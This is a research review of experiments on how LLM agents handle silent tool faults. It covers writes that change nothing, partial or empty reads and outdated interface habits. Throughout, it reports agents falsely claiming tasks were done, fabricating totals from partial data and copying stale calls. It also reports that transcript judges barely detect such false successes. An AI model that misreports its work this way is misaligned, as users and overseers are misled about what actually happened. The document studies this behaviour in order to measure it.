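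Kaynar and colleagues had the same problem with a different labelling scheme. Their two model judges reached a κ of .58 when sorting runs into categories of behaviour, such as retry loops and drifting from the goal, but .91 when comparing the agents' final answers with the truth. Labels for noticing are reliable enough to show large differences, but I would not use them to rank two similar models.

 

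### Reasoning models said less and changed course more

The paired models allow a comparison within each family, on the same task and fault. The figures are the reasoning model's rate minus the ordinary model's, in percentage points:

| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
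| All 450 pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The pooled differences in noticing and in changed actions are statistically clear, but the difference in recovery is not (95% interval −9.3 to +4.5). Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model more with thinking of another course of action than with checking a returned value against the task.

That may be right, but a reasoning model could also produce the same pattern by noticing a problem while reasoning and acting on it without telling the user. If the judge saw only the visible reply, such a model would score low on noticing and high on changing course.

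The measure of changed actions compares the first call after the fault with the call that failed. An agent therefore counts as changing its action even if it accepts a corrupted value and moves on, but not if it becomes suspicious and repeats the query. The measure makes more sense for explicit errors, although repeating a call after a timeout is often right. The 10.4 points combine all four faults, so they don't show that reasoning models adapt better to silent faults.

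Three pairs are also too few to support a general claim about reasoning models. Only the Qwen3 pair shows a reliable difference on both measures, and Claude's difference in noticing is no longer significant when the analysis includes all its faulted trials. DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of its tool calls as plain text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and those calls never ran. All six models are well behind the current frontier, and the reasoning models had only 2,048 tokens for reasoning. Reasoning can help in other settings. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose by 8.3 points.

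### Whether noticing leads to recovery

Noticing a fault gave agents a small advantage in Kraishan's pooled data, even though the raw recovery rates were almost equal. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't, but the two groups contain different faults. The detection rates imply that about two thirds of the unnoticed faults were corrupted values, compared with a fifth of the noticed ones. Corrupted values were among the easier faults to recover from, while a missing tool, which agents nearly always noticed, was the hardest. If noticing made no difference, this mix of faults would put recovery at about 58% in the unnoticed trials and 55% in the noticed ones.

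Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. But this comparison mixes different models. The Claude models noticed more than most and also had the highest recovery rates, and scoring recovery against a model's own clean run favours models that behave consistently. Controlling for the model as well reduced the odds ratio to 1.29, which is no longer statistically significant (p = .098). Noticing may still help, but these data can't separate its effect from differences between models.

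In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen by having each take over after another agent's mistake. Completing the task depended on more than recognising the mistake. GPT-5.1 recognised the mistake in 33.9% of cases and, when it took over immediately, completed 23.4% of the tasks. Combined with a second model, Jedi-7B, it recognised almost the same share (34.6%) but completed 55.8%. Qwen3-VL-Flash recognised 63.9% and completed 54.9%.

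A better test is to give agents the knowledge and see what they do with it. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. The tool had accepted that request and reported success, so the action took effect in the wrong place, unlike a no-effect write. Twelve models then continued from just after the errors, with different amounts of help:

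| Help given | Errors corrected, out of 1,437 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 33 |
| The location of the wrong action | 33 |
| A repair plan | 151 |

Telling most models that something was wrong, or even where, made almost no difference. Some errors were impossible to fix, which lowers every row, but the last row shows that models could have corrected many more. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, was an exception. On customer-service tasks, it corrected 24% of errors without help, 29% when told something was wrong, and 37% when told where. gpt-oss-20b corrected no errors in its customer-service runs even with a repair plan, although it acknowledged the error to the user in 61% of them.

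*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) found that when data was corrupted, warning the agent about a suspicious result helped only if the warning listed other tools it could use. Warnings with the list raised task completion by 11.4 points over warnings without it. The experiment had 114 pairs of runs, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the bare warning. Agents that notice a problem unprompted may do better, since those in *FeatureArc* repaired 34 of the 50 earlier errors they noticed. But they left errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, and the few they caught may have been the easy ones.

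### What this implies for writes that do nothing

Kraishan's silent fault corrupts a returned value but leaves the action's effect intact, and the corrupted value may contradict something the agent already knows. After a write that has no effect, the agent's context is the same as in a clean run until it looks elsewhere. Until then, it should voice suspicion and decide to check as often as in a clean run, apart from random variation. The 58.8% figure therefore doesn't apply to no-effect writes, and any complaint the agent makes before checking would be right only by chance.

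An early read-back in such a test therefore measures how often the agent checks its work. Noticing can be measured only once the agent has seen evidence of the failure, for example when it lists the calendar and the third meeting isn't there. The experimenter can then record whether the agent mentions the missing meeting and whether it tries to restore it.

Kraishan's recovery rates are an even poorer guide to lost writes. In those tests the action had taken effect, so an agent that overlooked the corrupted value could "recover" by carrying on. An agent that became suspicious and repeated a booking might have ended up with two. Both possibilities make noticing look less valuable than it would be after a lost write, when an agent that carries on usually leaves the task undone.

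## Testing writes that are accepted but change nothing

Few experiments discard an agent's write and still return a normal response. The closest to a controlled test is Xu and colleagues' study, in which an agent scheduled a meeting with Grace and Erin but the calendar stored no participants. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail of the interface. Each version accepts a call written for the other and returns the same "accepted" response as for a correct call, but it ignores any field it doesn't recognise and leaves the record unchanged if it doesn't recognise a value. The agent can always read the stored state or search the current documentation.

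In two of the three arms, the agent completes one task, such as scheduling an event, and then gets another of the same kind. The service stays the same in the valid-experience arm, but in the outdated-experience arm it switches versions between the tasks and nobody tells the agent. In the third arm, the agent gets only the final task, so it has no experience. Xu and colleagues ran every version change in both directions, so a harder version affects all three arms. They counted an earlier task only if the agent got it right within ten attempts. The valid and outdated arms therefore differ only in the version on which the agent gained its experience.

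Xu and colleagues ran 12,624 episodes with six models across all the conditions and excluded 136, mostly because the agent never got the earlier task right. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026.

### Missing effects and wrong effects

Not every change in the experiment produces a no-effect write. Some give a number a new meaning, so an outdated call does something, but the wrong thing. The percentages below are success rates with outdated experience:

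| What changed | What an outdated call does | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the participants field | Creates an event with no participants | 24% or 49% | – |
| End time or duration | Creates an event of the default 30 minutes | 21% or 46% | – |
| Priority labels | Leaves the priority as it was | 33% or 51% | – |
| Direction of the priority scale | Sets the wrong priority | 36% | 19% |
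| Numbering of weekdays | Sets the wrong day | 48% | 27% |
| Numbering of months | Sets the wrong month, or nothing if out of range | – | 31% |
| Unit of duration | Sets the wrong length, or nothing if out of range | – | 15% |

Where there are two figures, the lower one is for a tool whose fields or values appear only in the documentation, and the higher one is for a tool whose definition, already in the agent's context, lists the current fields or values.

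In the priority-label row, the agent sends "urgent" but the service now expects "p0", so nothing in the record changes. In the two calendar rows, the service creates the event but loses part of the request. Success rates were similar in all three rows, so it seems to matter little whether the service drops the whole change or only part of it.

With incomplete documentation, which gave the range of a number but not its meaning, the study's agents succeeded in 63% of tasks with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. But all four changes in this comparison alter what a number means, so the outdated call usually had the wrong effect rather than none. The 63% also depends on which conventions the services used. Agents without experience always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

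The comparison with complete documentation is more informative about lost writes. Agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, and agents with valid experience succeeded in all of them. Agents with outdated experience from one earlier success succeeded in only 26 to 49%. An eighth change, to the mail client's default recipients, did no harm because agents always specified whether to reply to the sender or to everyone.

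Agents nearly always reported these failures as successes. When the documentation was complete, 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience ended with a message that the task was done. When it was incomplete, 405 of 438 did. Of the other 33 runs, only 12 ended with the agent telling the user that the change had not taken effect, and 13 ran out of steps. Xu and colleagues identified claims of success by keywords such as "scheduled" and "done", which should work reasonably well for short closing messages.

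Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of experience but not of silence, because they included no condition in which the service rejects the outdated call with an explicit error. Their experiment therefore can't show how many of the failures such an error would have prevented. The share is probably large, since agents usually respond to explicit errors.

Real equipment can fail in the same way. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an interface through which an agent operates a machine that coats mirrors with thin films. The command that controls a device takes arguments whose structure depends on the kind of device. The control software accepted one such structure but discarded the command without logging anything. The caller believed that a power supply was on when it was off.

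### Agents copy the call that worked

Agents with no experience searched the documentation before their first write in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when a number had changed its meaning. Agents with experience of either kind searched in at most 6% of runs. Skipping the search is efficient when the experience is valid, since those agents still succeeded, but after a change it leads the agent to repeat the old call.

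An agent's own earlier call can be enough to make it reuse an old field. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks with a renamed field or changed structure, the agent did not search, so the conversation contained no old documentation. In 61% of those cases, its first write in the final task still used the old field. Agents also copied details that did not affect the outcome. Where only the documentation described the fields, experienced agents always wrote the start time in the same format as before, while 77% of agents without experience chose that format.

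What agents wrote before acting suggests that they didn't distinguish valid experience from outdated experience. Among runs with some text before the action, agents referred to the earlier task in 24% of those with valid experience and 25% of those with outdated experience. In one GLM run, the agent noticed before acting that the tool definition no longer listed the field "duration_minutes", but relied on its past success and used the field anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

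More experience made the problem worse. Success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task of the same kind to 33% with three and 26% with ten. When the earlier experience was still valid, success stayed between 97 and 100%, so longer conversations alone don't explain the decline. Copying an earlier call doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has lost track of its goal, since a call that has worked ten times will usually work again.

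In these runs, the earlier task stayed in the conversation. In practice, agents often start a new session with only their notes, so Xu and colleagues also tested three other forms of memory: a file the agent wrote for itself and saw at the start of the new session, a search that retrieved the three most relevant entries from that file, and a reusable script the agent had written, together with its note. The final tasks now depended on the earlier one, for example by asking for a meeting with "my review panel". Without the earlier task, agents succeeded in only 3 to 10% of them.

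| Form of memory | Success, valid | Success, outdated | Searched documentation first, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 2% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 24% |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% | 34% |
| Script and note | 91% | 61% | 27% |

Agents performed worse after a change with every form of memory, but their performance fell less with notes than with the full conversation. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, which may partly explain the difference, though Xu and colleagues did not test the cause. The notes preserved the content of the task well. In at least 95% of runs with outdated experience, the first write contained the right information, such as the right people for the review panel. But 60 to 73% of the memory files also recorded the outdated interface field or value, as did 92% of the notes that accompanied a script.

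### Does reading back make the difference?

Xu and colleagues traced 350 runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, where the tool definitions specified each field's type. In 281 of them, the first write used the outdated form. Agents did not read back the result in 184 of these, and 183 of those runs failed. In the other 97, agents read back the result, and they corrected the error in 94.

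The first result is nearly inevitable, because an agent that sends the wrong call and doesn't check the outcome has no reason to send another. The second is harder to interpret, because the models chose whether to check. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Inkling never checked. Qwen3.8-Flash always did, and it used the outdated form in 88% of about 60 runs, so it accounts for roughly 53 of the 97 cases. A model that habitually checks its work may also be better at repairing what it finds. The 94 out of 97 is therefore weak evidence of what MiniMax-M3 would do if it saw an empty guest list.

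To learn whether reading back causes recovery, an experimenter has to vary it. Xu and colleagues did this when they replaced the agent's own earlier task with a history they had written. In one version, the history made a correct call, read back the stored record and confirmed it. In the other, it made the same call and ended with "Done." The agents copied the procedure along with the call:

| Earlier task | Read back after the first write | Success after a change |
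|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 30% | 46% |
| Written by researchers, with a check | 84% | 88% |
| Written by researchers, without a check | 17% | 58% |

The two written histories differ only in the check, so a difference between models can't explain the gap between them. The check raised the rate of reading back by 67 percentage points and success by 30. If it helped only by prompting agents to read back, then each additional run with a read-back raised the chance of success by

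(0.88 − 0.58) / (0.84 − 0.17) ≈ 0.45

on average. This is close to the maximum possible, because about half of the runs without a read-back succeeded anyway. Telling agents outright to check and correct their writes also raised success, to 91% with complete documentation.

The harm from outdated experience, measured as the drop from valid to outdated, was 54 points when agents had done the earlier task themselves but 11 points when they were given a written history that included a check. A researcher who writes a tidy example for the agent to follow may therefore remove most of the failure the study is meant to measure.

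The fault from He and colleagues that suppresses a change to an airline reservation is a no-effect write in the strict sense. It strikes a correct call, so it doesn't depend on outdated experience. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent treated the change as made. Models differed enormously in when they looked at the reservation again:

| Model | Before relying on the change | Only afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
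| deepseek-flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

These figures cover only the first repetition of each task that the model had solved with a working tool. The agent relied on the false response in all 84 runs where it hadn't yet seen the unchanged reservation, and in 17 of the 57 runs where it had.

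At least 13 of those 17 came from deepseek-flash, which read the reservation before relying on the change in 25 runs and accepted the false response in at least half of them. Reading back is therefore much less reliable here than the 94 out of 97 suggests. It may matter that Xu's agents could fix the problem by sending a corrected call, whereas He's agents had already sent the right one. When He's agents found the reservation unchanged, they had to disbelieve a success message without an obvious mistake of their own to correct. When agents checked the reservation only after relying on the change, though, they no longer stood by the claim at the end in 26 of 27 runs.

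The table may also make gpt-5.6-luna look more careful than it is. The interface contained a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back. He and colleagues removed it in 115 matched pairs of runs from four of the five models, including gpt-5.6-luna. Without the cue, the number of runs with a read-back fell from 61 to 18, and the number with one before the agent relied on the change fell from 54 to zero. The number of runs in which the agent accepted the false response rose from 76 to all 115. He and colleagues caution that this doesn't isolate the read-back as the cause, since removing the cue might also affect agents in other ways. But it does show that whether an agent checks can depend heavily on the interface, even for a model that had checked every time.

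Reading back also protects against the opposite fault, in which a write succeeds but the tool reports an error. In a case from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, went through, but the service returned an error. In one run the agent checked before retrying and paid Alex once. In another it retried before checking and paid him twice. Both runs passed all eleven of the task's automatic checks, so a test of writes should also look for changes nobody requested.

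### Commands that skip their action

The TRIPWIRE tasks test commands that fail silently without any injected fault. In the version of each task with the trap, a program prompts for input before it acts but gets no answer because its input is closed. One task replaces "rm" with "rm -i", so the command skips the deletion and returns status 0. Others add a similar prompt to commands that extract an archive or select which version of a program to use. The hidden script then checks the result, for example that the old logs are gone and the active ones remain.

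Yang and colleagues ran 15 of these tasks three times with each of five models, for a total of 225 runs. The agents had to end each run by stating whether the task was done. They completed the task in 153 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 34. In the other 38, they reported failure, hit an error or ran out of steps. Yang and colleagues report a comparison without the trap for only one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It succeeded in all 45 runs without the trap and in 33 of 45 with it.

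False claims thus made up 47% of the failures, far below the 347 out of 348 in the experiment on outdated experience. One reason may be that a command that asks for confirmation often prints its question, and seeing "remove this file?" with no answer gives an agent a hint that a bare "accepted" doesn't. Also, only seven of the 15 programs skip their action when the input is closed. In a migration task, by contrast, the script deleted a database and returned status 0, and the agent reported that the database's rows were still there. This was a false success, but the script did change something, so the 34 false claims are an upper limit on those about skipped actions.

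The model that completed the most tasks also made the most false claims. Qwen2.5-72B failed 10 of its 45 runs and claimed success in all 10. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a far smaller model, failed 19 but claimed success in only five. With so few runs, and models from 2024, these results don't establish that stronger models are less honest about failure. But they show why an experimenter should report false claims both as a share of all runs (22% and 11% for these two models) and as a share of failures (100% and 26%).

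Closing the input also made only a small difference. When Yang and colleagues instead left it open at a terminal where nobody typed, the commands waited until they reached a 30-second limit, and false claims fell only from 34 to 28. A timeout is a more obvious sign of trouble than status 0, but the models still claimed success in many of the runs they failed.

### False success when nobody breaks the tools

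Knowing how often agents falsely claim success without a silent fault helps show how much such a fault adds. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service conversations from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had tampered with their tools, so most of the failures are presumably the agents' own mistakes.

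| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. False success occurs in about 10% of all conversations in the airline and retail domains and 0.4% in telecom.

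Advani classified each failure by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as signs of false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human" as signs of honest failure. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels, but it excluded unclear cases. The method also can't distinguish an agent that never issued a refund from one that issued the wrong refund and described it accurately, because in both cases the database is wrong and the agent says "processed". The figures therefore include incorrect changes as well as missing ones.

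Advani suggests that telecom did better because the simulated customer has some control there and can check the state. In the other two domains, only the agent can change the records, and the customer has to rely on what it says. If a telecom agent says that it has fixed the phone and the phone still doesn't work, the customer can say so before the conversation ends. This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that agents usually drop a false claim once they see it contradicted. But Advani offers it only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of this kind and has just 15 false successes. The labeling might also contribute. A transfer to a human counts as an honest failure, so a domain in which agents often hand over difficult cases would look honest for that reason alone. A better test would keep the tasks the same and vary whether the customer can see the result.

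Differences between models were as large as those between domains. False success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps where some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. In 75.8% of the failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". The share falls to 49% if we include 1,042 runs by the same types of agent that stopped without recording anything, and count them as failures without a false claim. In a typical false success, the agent made calls that only read data, then claimed to have completed the task. The user sees the same result as with a no-effect write, but the agent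 never attempted the write. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

### Why transcript judges miss it

Developers often have a second model read an agent's transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 295 of the customer-service conversations. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help.

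The judges seem to have relied on how confident the agent sounded. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated conversations with phrases like "successfully processed" 0.27 to 0.36 closer to complete than conversations that admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. When the judges had to tell false successes from honest failures, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, well below chance, because they were more suspicious of the honest agent. Removing the closing message helped a little with the main task and produced the best score, 0.64, so wording is only part of the explanation.

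Better judges may overcome that bias, since most of the ones tested are now old. A write that changes nothing poses a harder problem. If the call was correct, the response was normal and the agent never read the record back, the transcript contains nothing to distinguish the failure from a success. He and colleagues saw this when they tested a model-based tool for diagnosing transcripts, which they had told what evidence would contradict each false response. The tool identified 93% of the runs in which the agent relied on a false response after contradicting evidence had appeared, and 90% of those in which the evidence appeared only after the agent had relied on the response. When the evidence never appeared, it identified 9%.

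Statistical classifiers have the same limit. Advani trained simple classifiers on word patterns and used them to flag the most suspicious 10% of customer-service conversations, which caught 72% of the false successes. Yang and colleagues applied the same method to the TRIPWIRE runs and caught 6 of the 34.

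## Testing reads that come back empty, partial or stale

When a read silently fails, the agent can examine the faulty response, whereas the response to a silently failed write contains no sign of the failure. How much the agent can learn from a faulty read depends on whether the tool returned nothing, only some of the data, or outdated data.

### What an empty result can mean

When a query returns no rows, there may be no matching record. But the service may instead have processed the query incorrectly, as when the people-search service found nobody for "vice_president", or the data may have been lost in transit.

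The agent's own question is often the best guide to which explanation is right. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave agents business tools that returned empty or broken results. One request asked whether a customer had returned or cancelled anything in the past year, and another asked for the balance of a particular account. Plenty of customers never return anything, but an account that a user mentions by number almost certainly has a balance. Suppose that the tool silently fails in a fraction *f* of calls and returns nothing when it does, and that a fraction *b* of the things users ask about really have no record. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an empty result comes from a failure is

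*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

If 5% of calls fail and come back empty, and 60% of customers had no returns, there is an 8% chance that an empty list of returns came from a failed call. If the failure rate is the same but only 1% of the accounts don't exist, the chance that an empty account lookup came from a failed call is 84%. The agent should believe the first empty result and doubt the second, even if the two responses are identical.

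The agent can also run a control query, which should return something if the tool works. For the customer, it can request all of last year's orders. If some come back, the customer number is valid and the tool is working, so there probably were no returns. If none do, the agent has learned little about returns but has a reason to warn the user that the lookup may have failed. For the account, it can reread one that it has read successfully before. Neither check is conclusive, because a service may handle one query properly and ignore part of another. An agent that can't check can still tell the user that the search returned nothing, without claiming that nothing exists.

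### Nine faults, four models

Kaynar and colleagues gave agents eight tools and 30 tasks, each of which needs between two and seven tool calls. They ran every task with all tools working and then with each of nine faults that could apply to it, three times per model, which produced 2,100 runs with a fault. The agents had 20 steps per run. A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the truth. The results, in percent of faulted runs, were these:

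| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 |
| All four | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model that is good at working around faults may still fabricate when it can't work around one.

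Both kinds of failure are broader than their names suggest. "Honest failure" includes runs that ended with no answer, which a weak model may produce for reasons other than honesty. "Fabricated" includes wrong answers that the faulty result supported, as well as invented ones.

The faults differed more than the models did:

| Fault | Error message? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
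| Partial success | No | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | No | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | Yes | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | Yes | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | Yes | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | Yes | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Command exits with an error | Yes | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Not found | Yes | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | Yes | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

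Only the first two faults are silent, and both degrade the data a tool returns rather than discard a write. Malformed output led to fabrication only slightly more often than a denied permission did, so a missing error message doesn't seem to be enough to mislead an agent. The data also has to look usable, as it does after a partial success. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-success runs.

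Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. In their analysis, the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. These figures support the ranking, but about 90% of the variance is due to other factors, including the task and chance.

### Changing only what the tool returned

In one task, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750, so the missing rows held

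48,750 − 32,000 = $16,750,

or just over a third of the revenue. The agent had added up its rows correctly, and only the words "across all rows" were false. Nothing about the figure of 32,000 looks suspicious, and anyone who checked the sum against the tool's output would have found that it matched. To catch the error, the agent would have had to find out how many rows there should be, for example by counting them with a different tool.

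This counts as a fabrication, although the agent mistook part of the data for all of it rather than inventing a number. The resulting total does as much damage to someone who relies on it as an invented one would.

The nine faults differ in several ways at once, which is why Kaynar and colleagues also ran the comparison that varied only the content of the response. The tool returned one of three things: a misleading part of the data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable. With 27 tasks, four models and three repetitions, each version had 324 runs:

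| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents answered correctly more often when a read returned nothing than when it returned half the data. They admitted failure about equally often in both cases, so nearly all the additional fabrications with half the data replaced correct answers. Every task had another way to find the answer, and agents that received nothing had more reason to look for it.

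The gap between the empty result and the explicit message is small, at 12 runs out of 324. If the runs were independent, its standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 3.8 points could easily be chance. On these tasks, an agent seems to have treated an empty result much like a message that the tool had failed.

That may not hold for other questions. An empty result is implausible when the task is to total a company's revenue, so *b* is low in the formula above. If the agent were asked whether any invoices were overdue, "none" would be a sensible answer, and the agent would have far less reason to look further. An experimenter could test this by returning the same empty result to both kinds of question.

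The average also hides large differences between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the explicit message. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 37% and 33%, and it accounted for about half of all fabrications that followed an explicit message. A small model may fabricate regardless of what the tool returns, in which case removing the misleading data would do little to help.

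### Accepting the data on first contact

One might expect an agent to fabricate out of desperation, after it has tried a broken tool again and again and is running out of steps. Kaynar and colleagues found the opposite. In runs with persistent faults, they counted how often the agent retried a call that had visibly failed:

| Retries of the failing call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Runs |
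|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% | 1,322 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% | 84 |
| 3 or more | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% | 129 |

The alternative explanation, called silent ingestion, is that the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees it, without retrying or commenting, and bases its answer on that data.

The table is good evidence against the desperation theory, but it makes the link between retrying and honesty look stronger than it is. A partial or garbled result never visibly fails, so runs with those faults fall into the top row almost automatically, and they have the most fabrications. Without these runs, of which there were about 650, the top row's fabrication rate would be roughly 14% instead of 20.7%, much closer to the other two. Kaynar and colleagues report that when the tool refused access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often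 the agent retried.

For the silent faults, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated the faulty call. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of the 609 runs where the fault fired, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues take the lack of repeats to mean that the agents had accepted the data, which they call silent ingestion. But an agent that distrusts a result may switch to another tool instead, which is a better idea when the fault is persistent. More than half of the runs with malformed output ended with the correct answer, so many of those agents can't have relied on the garbled data. Silent ingestion is a convincing explanation for the runs that ended in fabrication, but a less convincing one for all 554. Agents repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, which is too few to tell whether repeating it helps.

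### Written reasoning makes agents more honest, not more successful

Kaynar and colleagues also repeated the experiment with agents that chose their actions without writing any reasoning first. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without), so the share of honest failures must have fallen from 37.1% to 28.9%. Writing out their reasoning made the agents more likely to admit that they hadn't found the answer.

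Fabrication rose most when the data was misleading, from 38% to 52% with partial data and from 16% to 28% with malformed output. An agent that writes "this result looks incomplete" before its next action can act on that thought.

This result is compatible with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues tested the same model with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared models trained to deliberate at length with ordinary models, which can also write a few words before they act. A model can benefit from writing out its reasoning even if a related model with more training in deliberation does no better.

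The experiments also measured different outcomes. Kraishan's judge looked for a sign of suspicion right after the fault, whereas Kaynar and colleagues looked only at the final answer, so an agent could say nothing about the fault for ten steps and still get credit for an honest report at the end. The only outcome both measured was whether the agent recovered, and neither found a clear effect of reasoning on it.

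### Why judges agree more about answers than about behaviour

The final answer is also easier to grade than the agent's behaviour. On a sample of 216 runs, Kaynar's two judge models agreed on 67% of the behaviour labels (κ = .58) and 94% of the answer grades (κ = .91).

Judges are more likely to agree on answers by chance because there are only three categories, but kappa already allows for this. Working backwards from the formula gives chance agreement of about 21% on behaviour and 33% on answers. The difference in the judge's task matters more. To label behaviour, the judge reads a trace of around eleven steps and picks one category, but a single run can include a retry loop, a change of goal and a fabricated answer, so two careful judges may choose differently. To grade an answer, the judge checks whether it gives the right figure, a wrong one or none.

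High agreement between judges doesn't make a label correct. Both judges would call the revenue total of 32,000 a fabrication, so they would agree completely without distinguishing an agent that was misled from one that made up a number. An experimenter who cares about this difference can add a mechanical check of whether the stated value follows from the tool's output.

### What agents tell the user when there is nothing to report

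In Kaynar's tasks, the agent could often find the answer another way. Sethi and colleagues ruled this out so they could study only what the agent says. Their 1,024 items cover 16 kinds of internal system, such as banking, orders and medical results, and eight kinds of failure. Each item asks for one value that only the tool can supply, such as a product's stock level. The agent has to call the tool, may call it again on the next two turns, and always gets the same useless response. Two kinds of failure return the status "error" and the other six return "ok".

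They dropped 336 items that asked for something outside the tool's declared purpose, because an agent that said "this tool can't do that" would have been right. That left 86 items for each kind of failure. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received either a neutral prompt or a "deployment" prompt telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. These are the rates at which it gave a value without a warning or a false reason for withholding one:

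| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "ok", value redacted | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| "ok", value corrupted | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| "ok", value stale or expired | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| "ok", required field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| "ok", empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| "ok", cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

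Overall, the fabrication rate was 10.2% with the neutral prompt and 14.1% with the deployment prompt. It also rose with the deployment prompt in three other models, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

Redaction accounts for 39 of the 97 dishonest responses under the deployment prompt. Relaying the placeholder counts as fabrication here, but a user who reads "[REDACTED]" can see that something is missing, so these responses are probably less harmful than an invented balance.

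Cut-off responses caused the least trouble of the six silent failures that Sethi and colleagues tested, while partial data caused the most in Kaynar's experiments. These results are compatible because Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so the agent had nothing to give the user. Kaynar's truncated revenue table still contained rows that the agent could add up. In both studies, agents went wrong most often when the response contained something that could pass for an answer.

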